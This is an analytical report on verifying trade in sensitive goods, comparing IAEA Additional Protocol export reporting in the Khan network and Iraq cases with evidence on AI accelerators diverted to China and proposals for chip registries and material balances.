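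The most important omission from these reports is dual-use goods. After the discoveries in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted guidelines for exporting them. Its members are supposed to refuse to sell these goods for nuclear activities outside IAEA safeguards, but the Protocol does not require states to report dual-use sales to the Agency. A state must report an exported rotor tube but not the flow-forming machine that could make thousands of them. It also does not have to report unfinished metal, such as the 100 tonnes of maraging steel that Iraq bought for its centrifuges.

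There is a reasonable case for this limit. Many firms use dual-use machines and metals for civilian purposes, so if exports of these goods had to be reported, the IAEA would receive far more reports and learn little from most of them. But Iraq and the Khan network both relied heavily on dual-use goods. According to Mayhew, nothing in the Protocol prevents the Board from adding these goods to Annex II.

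The negotiators also disagreed over some materials in the secretariat's draft of Annex I. Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, explained that some items were a sure sign that a state had nuclear material, while others were only a hint. Beryllium was only a hint because a state could achieve the same effects without it. Tritium, a form of hydrogen used in advanced nuclear weapons, was a stronger sign because in practice it comes from reactors. The committee could not agree on beryllium, tritium, lithium-6 or boron-10, so it left out all four.

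### Proposals to update the annexes

Annex II reproduces a list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group used in the mid-1990s. The group has revised its list many times since then, but the annexes have not changed, and by 2023 nobody had formally proposed an amendment. The negotiators had expected regular updates and had made them legally simple. Any member state can send experts to a working group, which advises the Board, and an amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it.

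In 2022 Mayhew identified technologies that the Board could add to the Protocol's list of reportable exports, including tritium extraction plants and accelerator-driven systems, which are reactors that need a particle accelerator to keep running. A Swedish report estimated that an accelerator-driven system could produce three to four kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a nuclear weapon, so one system could make that amount in two to three years. The IAEA might not know about a system built away from a declared nuclear site.

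Another suggestion concerned Annex II's exemption for reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, a reactor would take 80 years to make eight kilograms. Mayhew acknowledges that these reactors may pose no immediate risk, but argues that a state could use a few grams to learn how to handle plutonium. This is a weaker argument for more reports than the one about accelerator-driven systems, particularly because the reactors' fuel would already be under safeguards.

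In 2023 Goodman and Stern proposed ways to start the process. The secretariat could tell states what effect an update would have, and exporting states could advise on what the old list misses. States could also revive the 1993 voluntary scheme with an updated list. The scheme's list has its own amendment procedure, so states could try out a new list before accepting it as an obligation.

This approach has a precedent, since voluntary reports came before compulsory ones in the 1990s. But the scheme is currently poorly suited to a trial, because in 2022, 35 states and the European Union were committed to it, and few of those states had submitted reports.

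Politics is a bigger obstacle than procedure. The working group would normally decide by consensus, so a few states could hold up a recommendation. Another Board committee met six times between 2005 and 2007 to discuss ways to strengthen safeguards, including a proposal to consider updating the annexes, but agreed on no recommendations. According to Mayhew, many people saw that committee as a political body rather than a technical one.

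Some states may also object to taking rules from an exporters' association. When the Board adopted the suppliers' list for the voluntary scheme, it said it did so "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only". The delay has made the decision harder, because the Board would now have to consider almost three decades of changes at once.

Annex II follows a Nuclear Suppliers Group list that contains only items for nuclear use, and the group lists dual-use goods separately. Updating Annex II to match the latest version of that list would therefore not close the gap in dual-use goods.

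### Would the Protocol have exposed the Khan network?

The table below tests the Protocol against the network's sales to Libya. The dates come from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists every state's status at the end of that year.

| State | Part in Libya's purchases | Protocol in force in 2003? | Did Annex II cover the goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | SCOPE made L-2 centrifuge parts | No. Signed in November 2005, not in force by the end of 2024 | Yes, if officials recognised them |
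| United Arab Emirates | Firms in Dubai received parts and sent them on | No. In force since December 2010 | Yes, for centrifuge parts |
| Turkey | Workshops assembled motors and sent them to Dubai | Yes, since July 2001 | Probably, as specialised centrifuge equipment |
| Switzerland | A company machined motor housings | No. Signed in June 2000, in force since February 2005 | Possibly, as parts of centrifuge motors |
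| South Africa | Tradefin built a system to feed 1,000 centrifuges | Yes, since September 2002 | Yes, but the system never left the country |
| Pakistan | L-1 centrifuge parts came from there | No, and it has not signed one | Yes |
| Libya | It bought the goods | No. In force since August 2006 | Yes, but it would have had to confirm imports only on request |

Of the countries in the supply chain, only Turkey and South Africa had a Protocol in force in 2003. Germany's entered into force in April 2004, along with those of most other European Union members at the time, and Singapore's followed in 2008. Even with a Protocol in force, Singapore would not have had to report the aluminium that Bikar Metal Asia sold to SCOPE, because the Protocol does not cover ordinary metal.

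Turkey is the best test of export reporting because its Additional Protocol applied and the goods crossed its border. If Turkish officials believed the false end-user certificates that the workshops reportedly used, they would have had no reason to include the motors in their report. Nothing published suggests that a Turkish report alerted the IAEA to the trade.

South Africa had no export to report under Annex II, and Annex I did not cover Tradefin's system. Annex I covers making rotor tubes and assembling centrifuges, but not building the pipes and pumps that feed them. If Tradefin had made rotors as planned, South Africa would have had to declare the factory, provided the government knew about it. The lathe meant for that work went back to Dubai nine months before the Protocol took effect, and it was probably a dual-use machine that nobody would have had to report.

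#### If every exporter had been honest

SCOPE sent its first consignment in December 2002. If Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had both had Protocols in force, and SCOPE had known what it was making and had said so, Malaysia's report would have been due on 1 March 2003, seven months before the authorities stopped the BBC China.

The IAEA would have learned from the report that a trading company in Dubai had received specialised centrifuge parts. The Emirates had no enrichment plant, so the Agency would have had good reason to ask what the parts were for. An honest report from the Emirates would then have listed Libya as the next destination. If Pakistan had also had a Protocol and reported honestly, the IAEA might have learned of the L-1 sales several years earlier.

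Even then, the Agency would not have learned of SCOPE's last consignment in time. SCOPE sent it in August 2003, and the report would have been due on 29 November, eight weeks after the ship reached Taranto. Export reports could have led inspectors to Libya's programme, but intelligence agencies would still have had to find this cargo.

#### If exporters were deceived or lying

SCOPE's staff believed the story that the parts were for the oil and gas industry, so they would not have reported them as nuclear equipment, and Malaysia would have sent the IAEA a form marked "Nothing to declare" in good faith. The IAEA would have received the same form if Malaysia had been hiding the sale. More Additional Protocols would not have solved this problem, because somebody in Malaysia would still have had to recognise the parts.

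People who knew the truth, such as Tahir, could have left out the sale or given a false destination. An omission would have given inspectors nothing to ask about. A report with a false destination would have been more useful to the IAEA because it would still have described real goods. The Agency could have asked the named country to confirm that they had arrived, and might have discovered that the buyer had no use for them.

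Libya would not have filled this gap even if its Protocol had been in force, because an importer has to answer only when the IAEA asks about a specific export, and the Agency would not have known to ask. Under the system for Iraq, the importer had to file its own notice, so inspectors could notice if a buyer reported an import that the seller had not. Under such a rule, Libya would presumably have left out these purchases to hide its programme, but its false declaration would have given inspectors one more statement to compare with other evidence.

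### Protocols in force today

The latest full count, in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), lists 144 states with Protocols in force on 30 June 2025 and 47 states with safeguards agreements but no Protocol in force. Of the 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All six have Protocols that "vary significantly" from the model, according to NTI (2021). The number of states with both a Protocol in force and a comprehensive agreement was still 138 at the end of 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (2026), an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's annual safeguards statement.

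Several states with past or present weapons programmes or significant nuclear activities are not on the IAEA's list of signatories, including Argentina, Brazil, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have not signed either. Malaysia, Algeria and Belarus had signed but not brought their Protocols into force by the end of 2024. Iran signed in December 2003 and applied its Protocol provisionally from January 2016, but has not applied it since February 2021.

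Export reports can still help the IAEA in these countries, because an exporter with a Protocol must report its sales wherever the goods are going. Goodman and Stern note that the Agency can learn things about the buyer from these reports that it would not otherwise know. Saudi Arabia could become an important example. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a proposed nuclear agreement with the United States would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Exporters' reports could show what listed equipment Saudi Arabia had bought, though inspectors would have less power to look for it outside those sites.

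There is little public evidence of what the reports have achieved. The IAEA lists trade information among the sources it uses to assess states, alongside satellite images and environmental samples. Goodman and Stern write that analysts have used declared exports and other trade data to work out when certain activities started or stopped, and that these timelines sometimes contradicted what the Agency had been told. They do not name a state or say how much of the evidence came from reports under the Protocol.

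No published source appears to name a case in which one of these export reports exposed an undeclared nuclear activity. The IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, so it could have had such a case without making it public. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell how often exporting states leave out sales they should have reported.

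## AI chips that reached barred buyers

States with an Additional Protocol must report exports of centrifuge parts, but no such agreement covers AI chips. Most public evidence about chips that reached barred buyers comes from national export controls, especially US controls, and from companies, journalists and researchers. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced accelerators to China. China never accepted these limits. It does not declare its chips to foreign inspectors, and resellers there can trade restricted chips legally, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

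### TSMC silicon in Huawei's accelerators

Many companies design chips but leave the manufacturing to a foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the accelerators designed by the US company Nvidia. According to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*, TSMC stopped all shipments to the Chinese electronics company Huawei on 15 September 2020 to comply with new US rules. Press reports later attributed Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator to SMIC, a Chinese foundry.

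In October 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei accelerator and found a 910B made by TSMC. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B in 2024. Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

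Foundries build transistors in slightly different ways, so analysts can often identify a chip's maker from its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. But the die does not show who ordered it, so investigators needed TSMC's records. A foundry needs a chip's full layout to make it, so TSMC could compare the die with its customers' designs. Reuters' sources said that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips that matched the one in Huawei's accelerator. A full layout identifies a product much more precisely than the list of letters of credit that Iraq gave UNSCOM, where some entries described the goods too vaguely to identify.

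TSMC notified the governments in Taipei and Washington and stopped shipping to Sophgo. The timing is unclear. TweakTown says TSMC learned of the finding on 23 October, but *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) reported the same day that the company had already told US authorities. Heise's *Surprise* describes a mid-October meeting at which TSMC and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, reportedly discussed whether Chinese companies could obtain TSMC's technology.

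Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024). The public case against it rests on anonymous sources, because TSMC's order files are confidential. Even if those files showed that Sophgo ordered a design identical to Huawei's, they would not show how the dies reached Huawei. Heise raised the possibility that Huawei had stored the chips since 2020, when it allegedly stockpiled billions of euros' worth. In late 2023 Huawei released a laptop with a processor TSMC made in 2020. But if Sophgo's orders did match, an old stockpile is a less likely source.

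#### Did TSMC know?

Heise argued that nobody could order a chip like the 910B without TSMC realising what it was making. Tom's Hardware argued that an intermediary could not pass off such a complex design as its own. It also reported that TSMC had previously discovered a plan to make the 910B at its plants and refused the work.

These are good reasons to think TSMC could have recognised an AI processor. They are weaker evidence that it knew the processor was for Huawei, since a chip designer like Sophgo could plausibly have ordered one for itself. Under US rules, a seller is responsible for a later diversion if it had "knowledge" of it, and warning signs create a duty to ask questions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) states that a seller cannot escape this duty by avoiding the relevant information.

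The nearest precedent is the BBC China seizure. Police traced the seized parts to SCOPE, whose papers named only intermediaries and whose staff believed a cover story.

#### How many dies

Notebookcheck reports that Huawei obtained enough TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. This figure could refer to dies or to finished accelerators, and the difference matters because Huawei's newer 910C combines two dies. If it refers to dies, they would make at most about 1.5 million 910Cs. In either case, Huawei may have built fewer accelerators than the dies allow, because some dies fail and each accelerator also needs memory chips.

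TechInsights could not have produced such a total by taking apart a few devices. TSMC's records of its shipments to Sophgo would give a much better total, but TSMC does not appear to have published them.

TechInsights examined a Huawei 910C in August 2025. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that the chip's die was the same as the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent one. This suggests that Huawei was using up dies it already had. But TSMC had an interest in denying that the die was newer, and examining one device cannot rule out a second source.

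### The servers sold to "Company-1"

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted accelerators to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, two of them worked for the company that built the servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei Sun, was a broker.

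The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identified it as the US company Supermicro and the accelerators as Nvidia's H200 and B200. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro. No court has yet tested their allegations against the three men.

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. The servers usually went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repackage and send them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

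| Evidence | What it indicated | What it did not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's purchase orders | Company-1 had bought about $2.5 billion of servers | The customers in China |
| End-user papers | Company-1 would use the servers | The papers were false |
| Deliveries to Company-1 | The servers had reached Southeast Asia | The onward journey to China |
| Equipment in Company-1's warehouses | Servers with the right labels were in storage | They were non-working replicas |
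| The defendants' messages | Quantities and destinations in China | |

Every kind of evidence except the last supported the false account. An auditor drawing up a material balance could have compared the purchases with the equipment in the warehouse and found little or nothing missing. The Justice Department's summary does not describe customs forms for the journey to China, so it is unclear what the exporting country's officials saw.

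UN inspectors in Iraq valued sellers' records because the buyer could not influence them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that two of the seller's senior employees helped arrange the false orders. Supermicro's compliance team was apparently not involved, since the defendants allegedly prepared false records to get its approval and placed thousands of replicas in storage for its inspections, including an audit in August 2025. The seller's records were therefore partly independent of the buyer, but the compliance team could not detect the alleged deception.

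#### How investigators found out

Prosecutors have not said publicly what started the case. Records, an informant or a physical check could each have provided the first lead.

According to Epoch AI, BIS had blocked Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, so officials already had suspicions. The indictment says that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers. Officials could have used purchase orders to question whether it needed them, much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's growth media with its hospitals' needs. But they would also have needed to know the size of Company-1's data centres, which a seller's order book does not show.

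The most direct evidence prosecutors have described includes the defendants' messages and surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, rather than trade records. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who checked labels and serial numbers could still miss the deception unless they also tested whether the machines worked. In the nearest precedent, Iraq planted pieces of conventional warheads at sites where it claimed to have destroyed special ones.

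*Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that two Supermicro board members began an internal investigation after the indictment. Company investigators can examine emails and approvals that a foreign inspector would struggle to obtain, but the company decides what to publish.

### Other cases in 2026

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of the computer supplier Earthmade, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the indictment again alleges false end-user documents and shipments through Southeast Asia. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur before a buyer based in China received it.

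On 15 October, Malaysian customs officers physically inspected a shipment at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The exporter had declared them as electric components, so a search of customs data for AI servers would have missed them. Officials linked the shipment to a group behind five attempted smuggling operations, including one in June involving 72 servers. They did not say whether a tip had prompted the October inspection.

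### How many accelerators were diverted

Epoch AI estimates that buyers in China had received smuggled AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Researchers use the H100 as a unit of computing capacity, so a more powerful B200 counts as more than one. Epoch AI used two methods, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

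#### Counting from known diversions

For the first method, Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases accounted for almost 90 per cent of the total. The largest, the Supermicro case, accounted for about 141,000, assuming that everything Company-1 bought went to China. If only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically identified went there, and they had the same mix of chips as the rest, the figure would be about 29,000. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the servers were diverted, because the indictment said that most were.

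In the other large case, press reports cited by Epoch AI said that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. A simple material balance leaves about 50,000 accelerators unaccounted for.

As with Iraq's growth media, the gap does not show where the missing goods went. Some may have been in storage. In 2024 a US official found Nvidia equipment still in boxes at one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired a law firm to count its chips, according to Mohan's *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*.

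Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for the detection rate is 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a footnote. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give over 1.1 million, but after discounting the allegations Epoch AI arrived at a median of about 530,000.

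#### Counting from sales in China

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips. Reporters can find these sellers because they advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25.

The weak point is the average seller's volume, which Epoch AI assumed to be between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It took this range from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's two methods are therefore only partly independent of earlier work, and some chips appear in the evidence for both. The rough agreement between their results is reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that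 they would probably have overlapped anyway.

#### Comparing two countries' customs data

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares two governments' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. UNSCOM and the IAEA had planned to make the same comparison for Iraq, using notices from the seller's government and from the buyer.

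The $3.2 billion gap fits the Malaysian seizures, in which exporters described servers as something else. But it is not a count of accelerators, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently, and a shipment that passes through a third port may appear under different countries in the two sets of data. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation, found 50 individual shipments of restricted accelerators, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in about six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes.

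These findings are more specific than a national total, but they cover very little of the trade. The 50 shipments were worth less than half of one per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and acknowledged that its count was almost certainly too low. Some shipping records omitted the weight or freight cost, or gave suspiciously round values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

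#### A larger allegation

In November 2026 The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* alleged that a network of companies connected to a former Megaspeed executive had moved at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China since 2023. Outlook India puts the number of chips at about 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s, and notes that Reuters could not verify the allegations.

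If the figure is right, it is far higher than Epoch AI's 111,000 H100-equivalents for Megaspeed. The two figures may also cover different chips, because Epoch AI assumed that most of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s. Adding the figures could count some chips twice.

Reuters also reviewed shipping records for Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported between 2024 and 2026. NDTV's *Nvidia CEO's Affair With 'Spy' Helped China Buy $7 Billion Chips* notes that these shipments alone do not prove a violation, since H100s could legally be sold to Indonesia.

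| Estimate | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | Extrapolation from known cases |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Known diversions and sales in China |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | About $3 billion of servers | Gap between two countries' customs data |
| C4ADS | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million of accelerators | 50 individual shipments |
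| The Information | Since 2023 | At least $7.5 billion of chips | Reporting on one network |

The share of China's computing capacity that came from smuggling is also uncertain, because the total is uncertain. Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of its own estimate of China's capacity. It would be less than a quarter of the 2.8 million estimated in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Neither Epoch AI's smuggling estimate nor the Supermicro figures include rented capacity, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published its report.

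### Evidence from national controls

UN inspectors in Iraq had a list of prohibited items and the right to search for them. The United States decides by itself which chips to restrict. It has relaxed its controls on the H200, one of the chips in the Supermicro case, and placed a 25 per cent tariff on it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A total for smuggled chips may therefore include models that a buyer could later have obtained legally.

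Singapore does not enforce unilateral US export controls, but it prosecutes fraud. Its police have charged four people and four companies with making false claims to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. These cases could produce useful evidence about false end-user statements, but a buyer who told the supplier the truth might have broken no law in Singapore.

Malaysia introduced permits for exports and transshipments of high-performance US chips in 2025, under US pressure. On 16 November 2026 BIS introduced licensing requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. More licences will give the US government more records of first sales, but applicants could submit false documents, as Company-1 allegedly did to get its orders approved.

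US officials have export filings that list quantities and buyers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these filings show the total a company has received over time, not what it still holds. Tracing resold chips may require access to a foreign company's files and buildings, which is difficult to get without its government's cooperation. No agreement requires China to provide that access or to account for the chips already there.

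## Whether AI chips could be counted as Iraq's missiles were

UNSCOM accounted for all but two of the 819 missiles Iraq imported, whereas Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the number of smuggled AI chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference comes partly from the goods and partly from the conditions under which people counted them. The table compares four historical cases by the conditions that mattered most.

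| Condition | Iraq's missiles | Iraq's growth media | Iraq's chemical precursors | Libya's centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One known seller | At least two firms | Many firms and brokers | A network that bought in 13 countries |
| Marks on the goods | Serial numbers on engines | Labels on drums | None on the chemicals | Maker's logo on some boxes |
| Help from suppliers' governments | Detailed delivery data | Some replied | Some never replied | Mixed |
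| Inspectors' access to the buyer | Wide powers, but Iraq obstructed them | Same | Same | Prompt, once Libya gave up its programme |
| Home production | Engine parts, perhaps a few engines | None known before 1991 | About 5 per cent | Very little |
| Did possession alone prove a breach? | Yes | No, hospitals use media | Not always, because many have civilian uses | No, states may enrich uranium if they declare it |
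| Result | 817 of 819 accounted for | Iraq's story collapsed, but the balance never closed | Imports never fully verified | Libya's account of its main order "consistent" |

The missiles met nearly all of the conditions, with home production as the main exception, and the growth media met few of them.

### Which conditions chips meet

Few companies can make accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimated that fewer than two dozen factories could make efficient AI chips. Monitors at these factories could establish how many accelerators exist, as the supplier's data did for Iraq's missiles.

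Establishing who has AI chips would be harder. Iraq's missiles went from one government to another, while accelerators often pass through server builders, a few large distributors and, according to Avellar and Grunewald, a diffuse network of small resellers. Owners can then resell them. There are also far more chips than there were missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million.

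Chips carry better identifying marks than Scud engines did. An advanced accelerator has a serial number and also contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity to a remote computer. The key is useful because smugglers can forge stickers, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did on their replicas. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a first check, then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and testing its key. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

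The governments of countries that supply AI chips may be less helpful to inspectors than the one that sold Iraq its missiles. That government gave them figures on another country's arsenal. The United States has reason to trace chips that reach China, but under an agreement binding both countries, it would also have to reveal what its own companies hold.

Inspectors have no access to data centres like the access the Security Council gave them in Iraq after a war. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic that states could accept it. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But Baker notes that states are probably less willing to accept the burdens of verification for AI, which has been a lower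 priority for them than nuclear weapons. Inspections would also need to protect companies' models and data.

Chinese production poses the same problem as Iraq's home-made engines, on a larger scale. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips. But a known factory's output can stay secret if its government admits no inspectors. Baker lists ways to catch under-reporting, including instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on purchases of materials and monitors at the exits. Nearly all require the host government's consent.

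Suppliers' records might give a rough upper limit on the number of chips without that consent. Iraq could not have built more missile engines than it had turbo-pumps, and a factory cannot finish more accelerators than it has high-bandwidth memory for. If the three memory makers reported their sales, analysts could estimate the most accelerators China could have made with imported memory. The limit would be too low if China made its own memory or bought some through brokers.

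Chips do worst on the last condition. An Iraqi missile with a range of 650 kilometres was a breach wherever inspectors found it, but an accelerator is ordinary commercial equipment. Even smuggling one usually breaks the exporting country's law, not a promise by the country that holds it. An agreement could change this by requiring states to register every chip, so that possessing an unregistered one would be a breach. Similarly, the UN's plan for exports to Iraq let inspectors presume that an unreported item was for weapons.

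### A balance for five million accelerators

Suppose a group of countries agreed to account for 5 million accelerators made in their factories and drew up a balance two years later. All the figures below are invented except the failure rate used to calculate the fourth line.

| Accelerators | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 5,000,000 | Factories' production records |
| Exported outside the group | 1,500,000 | Export papers, buyers' statements |
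| Installed in declared data centres | 3,300,000 | Owners' lists, inspectors' checks |
| Failed | 45,000 | Repair records |
| Scrapped | 142,800 | Owners' statements |
| Missing | 12,200 | None |

The line for missing chips matches the result in Iraq, where 2 of 819 missiles, or about 0.24 per cent, were left unexplained. The same share of 5 million chips is about 12,200. This is a generous reading of the missile count. If the 14 missiles that Iraq said it had used as targets also count as unexplained, the share rises to almost 2 per cent, or about 97,700 chips.

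Owners could hide more chips in the other lines of the balance than the missing line contains. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, 45,000 of 5 million chips would fail in two years. If owners claimed an annual failure rate of 0.57 per cent, they could remove 12,200 working chips and the balance would still add up. Inspectors would have little basis for rejecting that claim, because the study's rate is based on about five replacements a year.

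Inspectors would therefore need to see the broken chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy these chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified disposal similar to that for chemical or nuclear materials. Baker adds the option of storing old chips until they are obsolete. Any of these would provide better evidence than the ingots Iraq presented as its melted engine parts.

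The export figure is just as vulnerable, because papers like those in the Supermicro case would have supported it. If 1 per cent of the exported chips had been diverted, 15,000 would be in the wrong hands but would not be counted as missing.

### What 12,200 chips could do

Shavit's paper gives the computing time that several AI models would need on Nvidia H100s. Dividing by 12,200 gives the following times, if every chip ran at full speed throughout. The last three rows are Shavit's projections for hypothetical larger models.

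| Training run | Total operations | Time on 12,200 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7 hours |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 days |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 days |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 months |
| Projected model, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 34 years |

Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so an actual cluster might take several times as long. Newer chips would shorten the times. If each missing chip did the work of two H100s, every figure in the last column would halve.

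This cluster would be small by 2026 standards, with about 0.06 per cent of the world's AI chips. The large sites that Epoch AI has catalogued house about 250 times as many. Its owner could not keep up with the leading developers in training new models, but could reproduce a leading 2022 model within days or run many copies of an existing one.

Whether the loss would matter depends on the limit an agreement set. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 12,200 H100s could perform in about a day. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take the same chips more than two and a half years. An agreement could therefore tolerate a residue of 0.24 per cent under the looser limits but not under the strictest. The same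 chips would also become more dangerous over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

### Registries and chains of custody

Proposals for counting chips mostly start from the factory, where the total is easiest to establish. Shavit proposed that an international group of governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip. It would work as follows:

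1. Monitors count the chips on the production lines of every advanced factory.
2. Each firm that cuts, packages or ships the chips is responsible for them until the next firm takes delivery.
3. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its unique number to that owner.
4. The owner reports any resale, loss or damage, and inspectors check a random sample of the entries.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains why the second step is needed. If the latest holder is held responsible for a diverted chip, every company in the chain has an incentive to watch its customers. This rule would be stricter than the US "knowledge" standard for sellers, but it would still have limits. In the Supermicro case, the latest recorded holder would have been Company-1, which allegedly took part in the scheme.

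A directory would also connect records that stayed separate in the Khan network. A seller could not name a fictitious buyer if the buyer had to confirm receipt under a verified identity. But a complicit buyer could confirm receipt and pass the chips on, so the chips themselves would need checking too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that customs officers compare chip shipments with the register and seize undeclared ones. Officers would have to open some crates at random to find servers that an exporter had described as something else.

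Governments generally lack such a register, but researchers broadly support the idea. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a register of chip locations in seven. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describes one too. By their count, only three of the eight include inspections of chip factories. That is a serious omission in the others, because a register that relied on chipmakers' own reports would be only as accurate as those reports.

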